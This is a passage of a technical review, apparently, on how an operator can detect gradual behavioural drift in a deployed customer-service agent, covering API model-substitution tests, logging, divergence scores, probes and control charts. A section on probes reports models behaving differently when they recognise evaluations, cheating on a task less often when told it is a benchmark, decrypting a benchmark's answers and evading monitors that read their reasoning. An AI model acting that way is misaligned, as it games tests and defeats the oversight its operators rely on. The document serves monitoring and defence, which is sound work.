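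In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, an unchanged model alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so only one token appears. Over 23 days, this test found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test doesn't work on services that hide the first output token.

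Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from short lists, such as numbers or colors, because different models tend to choose different items. They send five such prompts 50 times each and use a chi-squared test to compare the answer counts with those from a trusted source.

A provider might also change the model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognize them and use the claimed model just for those. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce. Both methods need a local copy of the claimed model, so neither works if that model's weights are secret.

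| Test | Requirement | Reported cost | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model equality testing (2024) | Answers only | Under $1 per test | Median detection 77.4%, with false alarms set at 5% |
| Log probabilities (2025) | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | AUC 0.915 |
| Border inputs (2026) | Visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly | AUC 0.90 |
| Choices from lists (2026) | Answers only | $0.003–0.048 per test | Over 99.5% correct on four models |
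| API-TAIL (2026) | Model weights | Under $0.16 per test, plus computing | False alarms at most 6.9%; detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |

AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because each study tested different changes. The 99.5% figure is also a poor measure of false alarms because Miao and colleagues averaged over 15 substitute models and only one unchanged model. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly rejected the unchanged model 8% of the time would still score 99.5%.

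None of these tests can show what caused a change. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, often led to rejection of three of the four models they tested. The retailer should therefore send its test prompts with fixed settings, separately from the agent's own instructions. Otherwise, an approved prompt edit could look like a new model.

Faults that affect few requests are especially hard to detect. Anthropic's routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so a test of 250 requests would include about 2 affected ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to check resellers, warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

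### What a perfect match leaves unknown

The refund agent may escalate fewer cases than it did during its trial even if every fingerprint matches, the required rules are in the context, all notes and documents come from permitted sources, and the model test finds no change. The source check examines each note separately, so it can't show whether hundreds of accurate, permitted notes have together made the agent less likely to involve staff.

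A match also can't show that the approved configuration works well. An agent that skipped the order lookup for 3% of refunds during its trial can keep skipping it while every setting matches. Conversely, a reworded greeting will cause a mismatch even if the agent treats customers as before.

The comparison is still useful when behavior changes, because it narrows the search for a cause. If escalations fall while the configuration matches, the retailer can set aside edited prompts and changed permissions, and first check whether its customers, the agent's memory or the meaning of the tools' results have changed. The retailer still has to count escalations to know that they have fallen.

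## Measuring behavior from traces and probes

### What to log

To compare escalation rates over several months, the retailer needs traces that record the same things in the same form. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. Each event record includes the agent, the system it ran on, the time and the kind of action. For a tool call, it also includes the tool's name and arguments, how long the call took and whether the system allowed it. Every event carries a serial number and a fingerprint of the previous event, so a deletion leaves a visible gap. Without this protection, a lost batch of escalations would look like a fall in the escalation rate.

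The format also records deployments, including model version changes, so an analyst can check whether a shift in behavior followed a known change. Sharif submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft had no formal standing and expired on October 17, 2026, but an operator can still use its fields.

Sharif is mainly concerned with security, so the required fields mostly describe actions. To investigate drift, the retailer also needs the model's inputs. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a framework for financial institutions, recommends logging the agent's written reasoning, each tool's results, the final output and a fingerprint of the input. The retailer should also keep the text of the input where privacy rules allow.

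Sharif's draft requires operators to minimize personal data and limit how long they keep it. It also notes that erasing a customer's data can break the chain of fingerprints. The retailer can reduce this conflict by storing weekly counts separately, since it can keep those for years after deleting the conversations.

### Turning traces into counts

Tool calls are the easiest feature to count. Suppose 100 typical conversations contain 100 order lookups, 60 refunds and 10 escalations, so refunds make up 35% of all calls. If the agent starts looking up every order twice, refunds fall to 22% of calls, even though the agent issues as many refunds as before. The retailer should therefore track each tool's calls per conversation as well as its share of all calls.

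Tool counts don't show the sequence of calls. An agent that issues a refund and then looks up the order has the same counts as one that does the lookup first. Counting pairs of consecutive calls would reveal the difference, but six tools make 36 possible pairs, so each count would be smaller and less certain. Where the specification requires a certain sequence, as R2 does, counting violations is simpler.

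Refusals are harder to count than escalations because the agent may refuse without calling a tool. The retailer has to define what counts as a refusal and then find refusals with a text search or a judge model, whose results can also change.

A rule's violation rate is better for detecting drift when it is measured over only the cases where the rule applied. Suppose 40 of 1,000 conversations involve a refund above $100, and the agent skips staff approval in two of those 40. It has broken R1 in 0.2% of all conversations, but in 5% of those where R1 applied. If large refunds became half as common, the 0.2% figure would halve even though the agent handled them the same way.

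### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

All these counts can change when customers bring different problems. The retailer can correct for this by calculating what the overall rate would be if the current mix of cases matched the mix during the trial:

standardized rate = Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the share of case type *j* in the reference sample and *r*ⱼ is the agent's current rate for that type. During the trial, 80% of cases were simple requests and 20% were disputes.

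In the earlier example where a fall in disputes lowered the overall escalation rate to 6%, the standardized rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which correctly shows no drift. In the example where extra disputes hid a change in how the agent handled them, the standardized rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 17.5% = 7.5%, which reveals the drift.

Standardization makes rare cases a larger source of noise. If disputes are 4% of cases, the retailer sees only 280 a week. With a true escalation rate of 30%, the measured weekly rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Case types that did not exist during the trial, such as subscription orders, have no weight, so they need to be reported separately. The method also can't correct for changes within a type, such as disputes becoming more complicated.

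### Jensen–Shannon divergence

An agent with many tools has many rates to follow. A divergence combines them into one number that measures how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dongre and colleagues used within conversations, becomes infinite if the agent calls a tool that never appears in the reference sample. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average. If *P* is the reference distribution, *Q* the current one and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, then

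JSD = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

A tool with a share of zero in one distribution adds nothing to that distribution's sum. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no tools in common.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) gives an example with six tools. The reference and drifted segments each contain 50 calls from a simulated agent.

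| Tool | Reference | Drifted | Average | Contribution (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read (safe) | 36% | 16% | 26% | 0.028 |
| Query (safe) | 36% | 10% | 23% | 0.056 |
| Write (moderate risk) | 14% | 32% | 23% | 0.026 |
| Send (moderate risk) | 6% | 38% | 22% | 0.094 |
| Execute (high risk) | 4% | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Delegate (high risk) | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.224 |

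The "send" tool, for instance, contributes ½ × 0.06 × log₂(6/22) + ½ × 0.38 × log₂(38/22), or 0.094 bits. That is over two fifths of the total, so an investigator can also use the individual contributions to decide where to look.

### How much divergence chance produces

Two samples from an unchanged agent will almost always differ a little. For *k* tools and samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent calls, the average divergence from chance alone is approximately

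(*k* − 1)/(8 ln 2) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) bits.

With six tools and 50 calls in each sample, chance alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.04 bits, and about one comparison in 20 would exceed 0.08 bits. Fernandez's 0.22 bits is much more than chance would normally produce.

Earlier stages of the same drift would be much harder to detect. When the agent has moved a quarter of the way from the reference mix to the drifted one, the true divergence is about 0.02 bits, half the average divergence that chance alone produces. With 1,000 calls in each sample, chance would produce about 0.002 bits, and the same shift would be clear.

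Calls from the same conversation are not independent, so a large sample containing many of them helps less than its size suggests. The retailer can allow for this by drawing whole conversations at random from its reference sample, instead of single calls, when it estimates the noise.

The random samples must also match the sizes used in monitoring. Narayanan and Nagaraj show why in a simulation that compares an average over 500 reference runs with one over the latest 100. They measure cosine distance between average vectors, but its noise also scales with 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, here 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. A common shortcut estimates the noise by splitting the 500 reference runs into halves, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The resulting threshold was too low and flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, instead of the intended 5%. Using random samples of 500 and 100 removed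 the problem.

A single divergence can also hide a change in the rate that matters most. If the refund agent's escalation rate falls from 10% to 6%, the divergence between "escalated" and "not escalated" is only 0.004 bits. The retailer would probably miss the fall in a summary of all the agent's tools but would easily notice it in a weekly count of escalations.

### Adding rule violations to the score

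The agent can change its mix of tools without breaking a rule, or break a rule without changing its mix of tools. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore combine both in one drift score:

*D* = 0.6 × [Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − σᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ] + 0.4 × JSD.

Here σᵢ measures compliance with rule *i*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ᵢ is the rule's weight. The divergence compares a sliding window of recent actions with a reference session in which the agent complied with its contract. The factors 0.6 and 0.4 are defaults that an operator can change.

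For Fernandez's two distributions, with no violations, the score is 0.4 × 0.224 = 0.09. An agent that breaks one of ten equally weighted rules at every step, with no change in its tool use, scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The default score can be higher for a harmless change in tool use than for constant violation of a rule. A dashboard should show the tool-use and violation parts separately, along with the compliance rate for each rule.

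### Can checks on single actions reveal drift?

Fernandez argues that enforcement systems, which allow or block actions, cannot show whether an agent still behaves as approved. Suppose a refund agent escalates 10% of cases one week and none the next, using only permitted tools in both. A program that checks each action separately reports no violations for either week, so a reader can't tell from its reports which week matches the approved behavior.

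Let *A*₀ be the set of traces that fit the approved behavior, and let *g*(τ) be 1 if any action in trace τ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Fernandez assumes "local observability", which means that *g* depends only on checks of individual actions against fixed rules, and proves that no function *f* satisfies *f*(*g*(τ)) = 1 exactly when τ belongs to *A*₀. The proof uses one trace inside *A*₀ and one outside it, both with *g* = 0, so any function of *g* has the same value for both. Fernandez also shows that traces can move steadily further from *A*₀ while *g* stays at 0.

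The theorem also depends on Fernandez's description of the approved behavior, *A*₀, as a property of the whole trace, such as its mix of tools. This excludes rules such as "never use a forbidden tool", which a check on single actions would identify perfectly. Once approval depends on the whole trace and the checker examines only separate actions, the conclusion follows almost immediately.

The local observability assumption doesn't hold for every known practical enforcement system, although Fernandez thinks it does. ContrAgent, Xiao and colleagues' checker, follows rules across a sequence of actions. A program can also check R4, which sets a range for the weekly escalation rate. The theorem is a good reason to write rules about sequences and rates, but it doesn't show that rule checking in general must miss drift.

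### Fernandez's simulations

Fernandez proposes a three-part score that uses a reference sample frozen at approval. The score is the sum of 0.40 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the tool mix, 0.35 times the average risk of the tools used, and 0.25 times the change in delegation depth (the number of levels through which agents pass work to other agents). Fernandez then smooths the score over time.

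Fernandez tested it in three simulations of 300 steps each, with drift beginning at step 50. An alert was triggered when the score reached 0.20. For comparison, Fernandez ran a moving-reference detector that measured the divergence between the latest 30 steps and the agent's own history.

| Simulated drift | Steps from onset to alert | Final score, fixed reference | Final score, moving reference |
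| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe tools fall from 75% to 15% of calls | 206 | 0.217 | 0.270 |
| Delegation grows from one level to five | 80 | 0.389 | 0.201 |
| Safe tools fall to 20% of calls and high-risk ones rise from 5% to 20% | 208 | 0.213 | 0.295 |

The enforcement system reported no violations in all 900 steps. The design guaranteed this, because the agent had no access to either forbidden tool and the limit on delegation was ten levels.

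The alerts came late. By step 206 of the first drift, the share of calls that went to safe tools had already fallen from 75% to about 26%. In runs of 1,000 steps, where the same changes happened more slowly, the alerts were delayed by 744, 286 and 752 steps.

One reason for the delay is that the score seems to average over the agent's whole history. The tool shares and risk values that Fernandez lists give an average risk of 0.448 for the last 50 calls in the first simulation, but the reported average is 0.3465, close to what the simulation's settings imply for all 300 steps. If an agent behaved well for a year before drifting, that history could delay the alert much further. A sliding window, like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues use, avoids this.

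The threshold of 0.20 is also close to the score of an agent that has not drifted. Fernandez gives the reference segment a score of 0.1535, compared with 0.2167 at the end of the first drift. More than half of the reference score comes from the average risk of the agent's tools (0.35 × 0.248 = 0.087), which adds to the score even when it hasn't changed. Fernandez does not report how often an unchanged agent would reach the threshold. Without that rate, the delays can't show whether the detector is useful, because a detector can alert sooner by raising more false alerts.

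Two further tests used real agent software. In the first, Fernandez ran the score in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Over six runs, the alert came an average of 126 steps after the change began. A mock model chose the tools by preset probabilities, so this tested the software connection, not a language model's behavior. In the second test, on the workflow tool n8n, the score passed a higher threshold of 0.30 within nine steps of the change. Neither test shows how the score would respond to a real agent's natural variation.

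The comparison with a moving reference is inconclusive. The moving detector ended with the higher score in two of the three simulations, but the two detectors use different scales, so their scores can't be compared without a false-alarm rate for each. In the first simulation, the moving detector's score fell from a peak of 0.388 to 0.270, which Fernandez attributes to the drifted behavior entering its reference. In the delegation test, the moving detector did worse because it did not measure delegation. A fair test would give both detectors the same features and change only the reference.

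The general argument for a fixed reference is still strong. If the refund agent's escalation rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week, from 10% to 6% over 40 weeks, it is never more than about 0.45 points below the average of the previous eight weeks. That gap is only slightly larger than the weekly standard deviation of about 0.36 points. By the end of the 40 weeks, the rate is 4 points below its level in the trial.

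Sharif's draft calls for both a 24-hour baseline and a 90-day one, and treats a widening gap between them as a warning. This would catch drift over several weeks, but drift over two years would move the 90-day baseline too, so the retailer would still need the sample from its trial.

### What other measurements can miss

Tool counts don't measure what the agent tells customers. To monitor its answers, the retailer can use a separate model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It can then compare the average embedding of this month's answers with that of the reference sample. This can reveal a change in tone or subject that no one defined in advance. It may miss a small but important change, such as a refund of $96 instead of $104, because the two answers are otherwise the same.

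For coding agents, the structure of the work can be more informative. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that divides each session into phases, such as finding a bug, reproducing it, editing the code and validating the fix. LivePlan then uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns, including editing before finding the bug, submitting without validation, repeating a cycle of actions and staying in one phase for too long.

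LivePlan uses these patterns to decide when to give an agent corrective advice, but an operator could also count them each week. Like ContrAgent, LivePlan applies its rules without a judge model. But the rules assume a standard way of working, and a difficult bug may require a long search. An agent can also complete every phase and still write a bad fix.

Nautilus Compass (Wang, 2026) compares text with written examples called anchors. Some anchors describe good habits, such as checking that a website works after an update, and others describe bad ones. The score for a message is its average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

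The wording of the anchors mattered more than the choice of embedding model. When Wang replaced abstract maxims with first-person descriptions of tasks, the AUC rose from 0.51, about chance, to 0.79. It reached 0.92 only after Wang added anchors based on mistakes in the same test set. In the abstract, Wang reports an AUC of 0.83 on separate messages from real sessions, but the section describing that test leaves the results for later.

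Compass scores the user's messages rather than the agent's actions, which is a more basic problem for drift detection. The score changes if users start making riskier requests, even if the agent handles each request as before, and stays the same if only the agent changes. Wang also traced about 80% of the false alerts in his own sessions to messages inserted by the surrounding software. Adding the alerts to six models' prompts had no significant effect on their behavior overall, although the models became somewhat better at resisting false claims that an agreement had been made.

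An agent's stated reasoning may change even when its decisions do not. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts doing so for different reasons, which someone could exploit. They propose averaging the embeddings of at least 500 reasoning records for the highest-risk agents, having people review at least 10% of those records, and measuring how far recent reasoning has moved from that average. A new version of the agent's model or of the embedding model would require a new baseline.

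In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the method flagged all seven drifted agents and none of the ten unchanged ones. But the embeddings were artificial and the simulated drift was large, so real drifted agents would probably be harder to tell from unchanged ones. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that stated reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They treat a large shift in that reasoning as a reason for review, but don't take stable reasoning as proof that the agent is unchanged.

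### Probes and live traffic

A probe is a fixed test task that the retailer gives the agent at intervals. For example, it might request a $140 refund, for which the agent should ask staff for approval. Since the request is the same every time, a change in customers cannot explain a change in the answers. The retailer also knows the correct result in advance and can test situations that rarely occur.

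Live traffic includes problems that nobody thought to test. It also reflects the agent's accumulated memory and long conversations, which a short probe in a new session leaves out. The retailer can include memory by running probes on a copy of the live agent with its current notes, which also keeps the probes from adding notes to the live agent's memory.

A model may also recognize a probe as a test and behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compares safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched.

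Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted the rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A probe may therefore partly measure what the model thinks is being tested.

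peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a large effect in the more familiar direction. The test offered Anthropic's models a chance to cheat on a task. A line at the start of some prompts stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single environment. It may also be compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found, because the added line hints at what the test measures.

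These figures show how a model upgrade could mislead a drift monitor. An operator whose probes looked like tests would have seen cheating fall from 53% to 7% after the upgrade, but with the line removed, it fell only from 57% to 34%. A constant difference between probes and live behavior does little harm to a comparison over time, but here the difference grew from 4 percentage points to 27.

Other recent evidence suggests that newer models recognize tests more often. According to excerpts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is another weakness of relying on stated reasoning. OpenAI has separately warned that a model's thoughts about how it is being graded or overseen may not stay visible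 in its written reasoning.

In Anthropic's audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. An operator needs that information to correct a probe's results.

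Fixed probes can also become known. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a public test of web research in which the model sometimes recognized the test and decrypted the answers. The retailer should keep its probes private and replace some of them regularly. If it runs the old and new probes together for a few weeks, it can tell a change in the agent from a change in the probes.

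Replaying recorded conversations is a compromise between probes and live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehavior from simulated deployment, based on internal traffic from the company's coding agent, Codex. The retailer could give its agent the opening of a real refund conversation and copies of its tools that cannot move money. This looks more natural than an invented case, but the rest of the recording stops being useful once the agent acts differently from the original. If the original agent asked for a photo of the damage and the new one offers a refund, the customer's recorded reply no longer makes sense. The retailer can compare only the agent's next action, or it can use another model to play the customer, though that model's behavior may also drift.

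Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun directly tracking the gap between tests and real use. The retailer could do the same by choosing live cases that resemble each probe, such as refund requests between $100 and $200, and comparing the live and probe approval rates every month. If the probe rate stays level while the live rate falls, either the live cases have changed in a way the matching missed, or the agent is treating probes differently from live cases.

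## Deciding when a slow change is real

The retailer needs a rule for deciding when a fall in the refund agent's escalation rate is too large, or has lasted too long, to be chance. Statisticians call this problem sequential detection, because the data keep arriving and the choice between raising an alert and waiting comes up again after each measurement. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, applies it to deployed language models. Each interaction produces a score *Z*, such as 1 if the agent escalated the case and 0 if it didn't. The alert comes at the first time *t* when a statistic *W*, calculated from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold *b*:

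τ = min{*t* : *W*ₜ(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*}.

A higher *b* means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. How much longer depends on the statistic the retailer chooses and on the reference it compares the scores with.

### Why repeated ordinary tests fail

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if someone runs it once, on a sample of a size chosen in advance. If the retailer tests each day's conversations separately, an unchanged agent has a 51% chance of causing at least one false alarm within two weeks (1 − 0.95¹⁴) and a 99% chance within 90 days.

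Testing all the data collected so far, instead of one day's, slows the growth in the chance of a false positive because successive tests share most of their data, but it doesn't stop it. Klim McPherson showed in 1974 that testing the accumulating data of a clinical trial ten times raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no effect and ran a 5% test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. About 35% of the surveys produced a false positive at some point. With independent data and no end date, the chance eventually reaches 100%.

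A clinical trial has a fixed number of tests, so its designers can choose a threshold that accounts for all of them. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten tests keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The retailer's monitor runs indefinitely, so it needs a different kind of limit, usually the average run length, which is the average time until an alert when nothing has changed. *E-detectors* (2022) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of this length, so an average run length of 1,000 days means one false alarm per 1,000 days.

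*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a limit on the average time to a false alarm alone allows false alarms to cluster at the start. For example, a monitor that raised a false alarm on its first day half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 days, would average about 1,000 days.

### Shewhart and CUSUM charts

Factories have used control charts for this problem since the early twentieth century. The simplest is the Shewhart chart. Let *x*ₜ be the measurement on day *t*, μ₀ its average in the reference sample and σ its standard deviation from day to day when nothing has changed. The chart signals when

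|*x*ₜ − μ₀| > 3σ.

If the measurements follow a normal distribution, one will cross one of these limits by chance alone about once in 370 days. For the refund agent, μ₀ is 10% and σ is about 0.95 percentage points, so the limits are roughly 7.15% and 12.85%.

The Shewhart chart uses only the latest value. Ten days in a row at 9% would be strong evidence of a fall, but none of those days comes near the lower limit. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence. To detect a fall, it starts at *C*₀ = 0 and calculates

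*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + (μ₀ − *x*ₜ)/σ − *k*),

with an alert when *C*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted every day, which pulls the sum back toward zero unless the measurements stay low. The maximum with zero stops a run of high days from building up a credit that would delay a later alert.

Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance, *k*, is half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. With that choice, no other chart with the same average run length detects a sudden shift of that size sooner on average. A common default is *k* = 0.5, which targets a shift of one standard deviation.

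The threshold sets the false-alarm rate, and raising it adds relatively little delay in detecting a real change. With *k* = 0.5, a threshold of 3.5 gives about one false alarm per 200 days, and 5.07 gives one per 1,000. According to an approximation in the same slides, the average delay in detecting a sudden fall of one standard deviation rises only from about 7 days to 10.5. As the threshold rises, false alarms become rarer roughly exponentially, while the delay grows roughly linearly.

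### A fall of 0.1 points a day

Suppose the refund agent's true escalation rate starts at 10% and falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. The table assumes that each day's measurement matches the true rate exactly. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, and the last column compares each day's rate with the average of the previous 14 days.

| Day | Escalation rate | Gap from the fixed 10% | CUSUM | Gap from the previous 14 days |
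| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 9.5% | 0.5 points | 0.03 | 0.43 points |
| 10 | 9.0% | 1.0 | 1.74 | 0.68 |
| 14 | 8.6% | 1.4 | 5.01 (alert) | 0.75 |
| 29 | 7.1% | 2.9 (Shewhart alert) | | 0.75 |
| 60 | 4.0% | 6.0 | | 0.75 |

The true rate falls below the Shewhart limit between days 28 and 29, but the first alert would usually come sooner, because the measured rate can dip below the limit by chance while the true rate is still above it. Allowing for this, the first Shewhart alert comes on about day 18 on average. The average for CUSUM stays close to day 14.

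Published calculations for steady drift also show that a CUSUM alerts sooner than a Shewhart chart. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) reports that a Shewhart chart takes an average of 19.1 steps to alert when the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations per step, a figure Knoth reproduces in *xDshewhartrunsrules.arl*. Knoth's *xDcusum.arl* lists 14.7 steps for a CUSUM with a slightly higher threshold of 5.62. If both charts watched only for falls, the refund agent's CUSUM would also raise fewer false alarms, averaging about 940 days between them, compared with about 740 for its Shewhart chart.

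Slower drift takes longer to detect but does less damage before detection. At 0.01 standard deviations per step, the listed average detection times are 96 steps for the Shewhart chart and 62 for the CUSUM. By step 62, the refund agent's rate would have fallen by about 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 points at the CUSUM alert in the faster case.

The CUSUM also gives a rough starting date for the drift, which the retailer can compare with its log of edits. This date is the day after the sum was last at zero. When drift is gradual, it tends to be later than the true start. In the example it is day 5, because the gap on the first four days is smaller than the allowance.

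All this assumes the reference is accurate. Suppose the approved trial lasted two weeks and measured 10% when the agent's true rate was 9.75%, an ordinary sampling error for 14,000 conversations. The gap would add to the CUSUM every day, so an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm about every four months instead of every two and a half years. A fixed reference needs a long trial or, if the trial is short, a higher threshold to allow for sampling error.

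The calculations also assume that days are independent. Bourazas shows that with a correlation of 0.5 between successive measurements, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm per 200 steps produces one per 38. Escalations could be correlated because a late delivery truck causes complaints for several days, or because Mondays differ from Saturdays. The usual remedy is to model these patterns and chart what the model leaves unexplained. The retailer should fit that model to the reference sample, because a model fitted to recent data could treat the drift as a pattern.

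### Tests that stay valid however often anyone looks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate within a set limit no matter how often someone checks the results or when they stop. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) proposed such tests for companies that watch their website experiments continuously.

A bettor starts with $1 and bets, on each conversation, that the refund agent's escalation rate has dropped to 8%. If the agent escalates the case, the money is multiplied by 0.8 (8% ÷ 10%). If it doesn't, the money is multiplied by about 1.022 (92% ÷ 90%). If the true rate is 10%, these bets are fair, so the average gain is zero. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the rule that in a series of fair bets, the chance of *ever* doubling the money is at most one half. By the same rule, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most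 one in 20. The retailer can therefore check the total after every conversation and raise an alert at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the agent's whole life.

If the rate has dropped to 8%, a typical day of 1,000 conversations multiplies the money by about 11, so it passes $20 on the second day.

An anytime-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest amount the bet has reached so far. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it so that, if nothing has changed, it has at most a 5% chance of ever dropping below 0.05. An ordinary p-value has that guarantee only if the data are checked only once. In the simulated surveys where ordinary tests gave 35% false positives, the anytime-valid version stayed below 5%.

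A single bet is poorly suited to an agent that behaves well for months and then drifts. On a typical day at 10%, the bet loses about 92% of its money, and after a month it has almost nothing left to grow from. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, describe a solution, which is to start a new $1 bet every day and add up the money in all of them. If the retailer raises an alert when the total reaches *A* dollars, then for an unchanged agent

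average time to a false alarm ≥ *A* days, and

chance of a false alarm within *m* days ≤ *m*/*A*.

With *A* = 1,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 90 days is at most 9%. This limit prevents false alarms from bunching early, which a limit on their average rate alone would allow.

The retailer could also require that the chance of ever raising a false alarm be at most 5%. It would then have to divide a single dollar among all the bets it will start, so later bets would begin with less and take longer to reach the threshold. Saha and Ramdas show that the extra delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For an agent that may run for years, a rare false alarm is probably better than a monitor that slowly becomes less responsive.

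These guarantees cover only the error from checking the data repeatedly. If the trial measured the wrong rate, or an outage pushes many customers toward staff at once, the bets are no longer fair. A bet on 8% also loses money when the true rate is 9.5%, so the retailer would have to divide each day's dollar among bets on several possible rates. For a daily rate with a well-measured reference, a CUSUM is simpler and usually fast enough. Anytime-valid tests are more useful when people check a dashboard at irregular times, or when there are too few data for the normal approximation.

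### When the reference moves with the agent

Many monitors compare an agent with its own recent behavior instead of a fixed sample, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). The paper cites work by Shukla in which such monitors detected four kinds of anomaly faster than fixed thresholds did.

The advantage is clearest after a legitimate change. Suppose gift returns after Christmas raise the refund agent's escalation rate to 12%. With the fixed upper limit of 12.85%, about one day in five would then trigger an alert. If a fault cut the rate overnight to 8.5%, the fixed chart would not alert, because 8.5% is within its limits. A chart based on the previous 14 days would have adjusted to 12% and would alert on the 3.5-point fall.

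The last column of the table above shows the drawback of comparing each day with the average of the previous 14 days. If the rate falls steadily by 0.1 points a day, that average lags by 7.5 days, so the expected gap stays at 0.75 points whether the rate has reached 8% or 4%. A Shewhart chart on that gap would have about a 1.6% chance of an alert on any given day, compared with 0.2% for an unchanged agent. An alert would probably come eventually, but it would look like one slightly unusual day, and the chart would not show that the rate had fallen by several points.

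A CUSUM does better here, even with the moving reference. The gap of 0.75 points is 0.79 standard deviations, which exceeds the allowance of 0.5, so the sum keeps growing and usually triggers an alert within the first month. If the drift is slower than about 0.06 points a day, the gap is smaller than the allowance and the sum no longer grows steadily. As the drift slows further, the alert rate approaches that of an unchanged agent. At 0.02 points a day, the escalation rate would fall from 10% to 6% in 200 days. A CUSUM with the fixed reference would usually detect this in about six weeks.

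### Agents that learn from one another

A fixed reference has its own problem when agents are supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this with five simulated agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent had a memory of questions and answers. Of 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, such as the weather. At every step, agents asked each other questions and stored the replies, which was the only way most of them could learn that an answer had changed. Agents that never replaced old answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, roughly the same as guessing.

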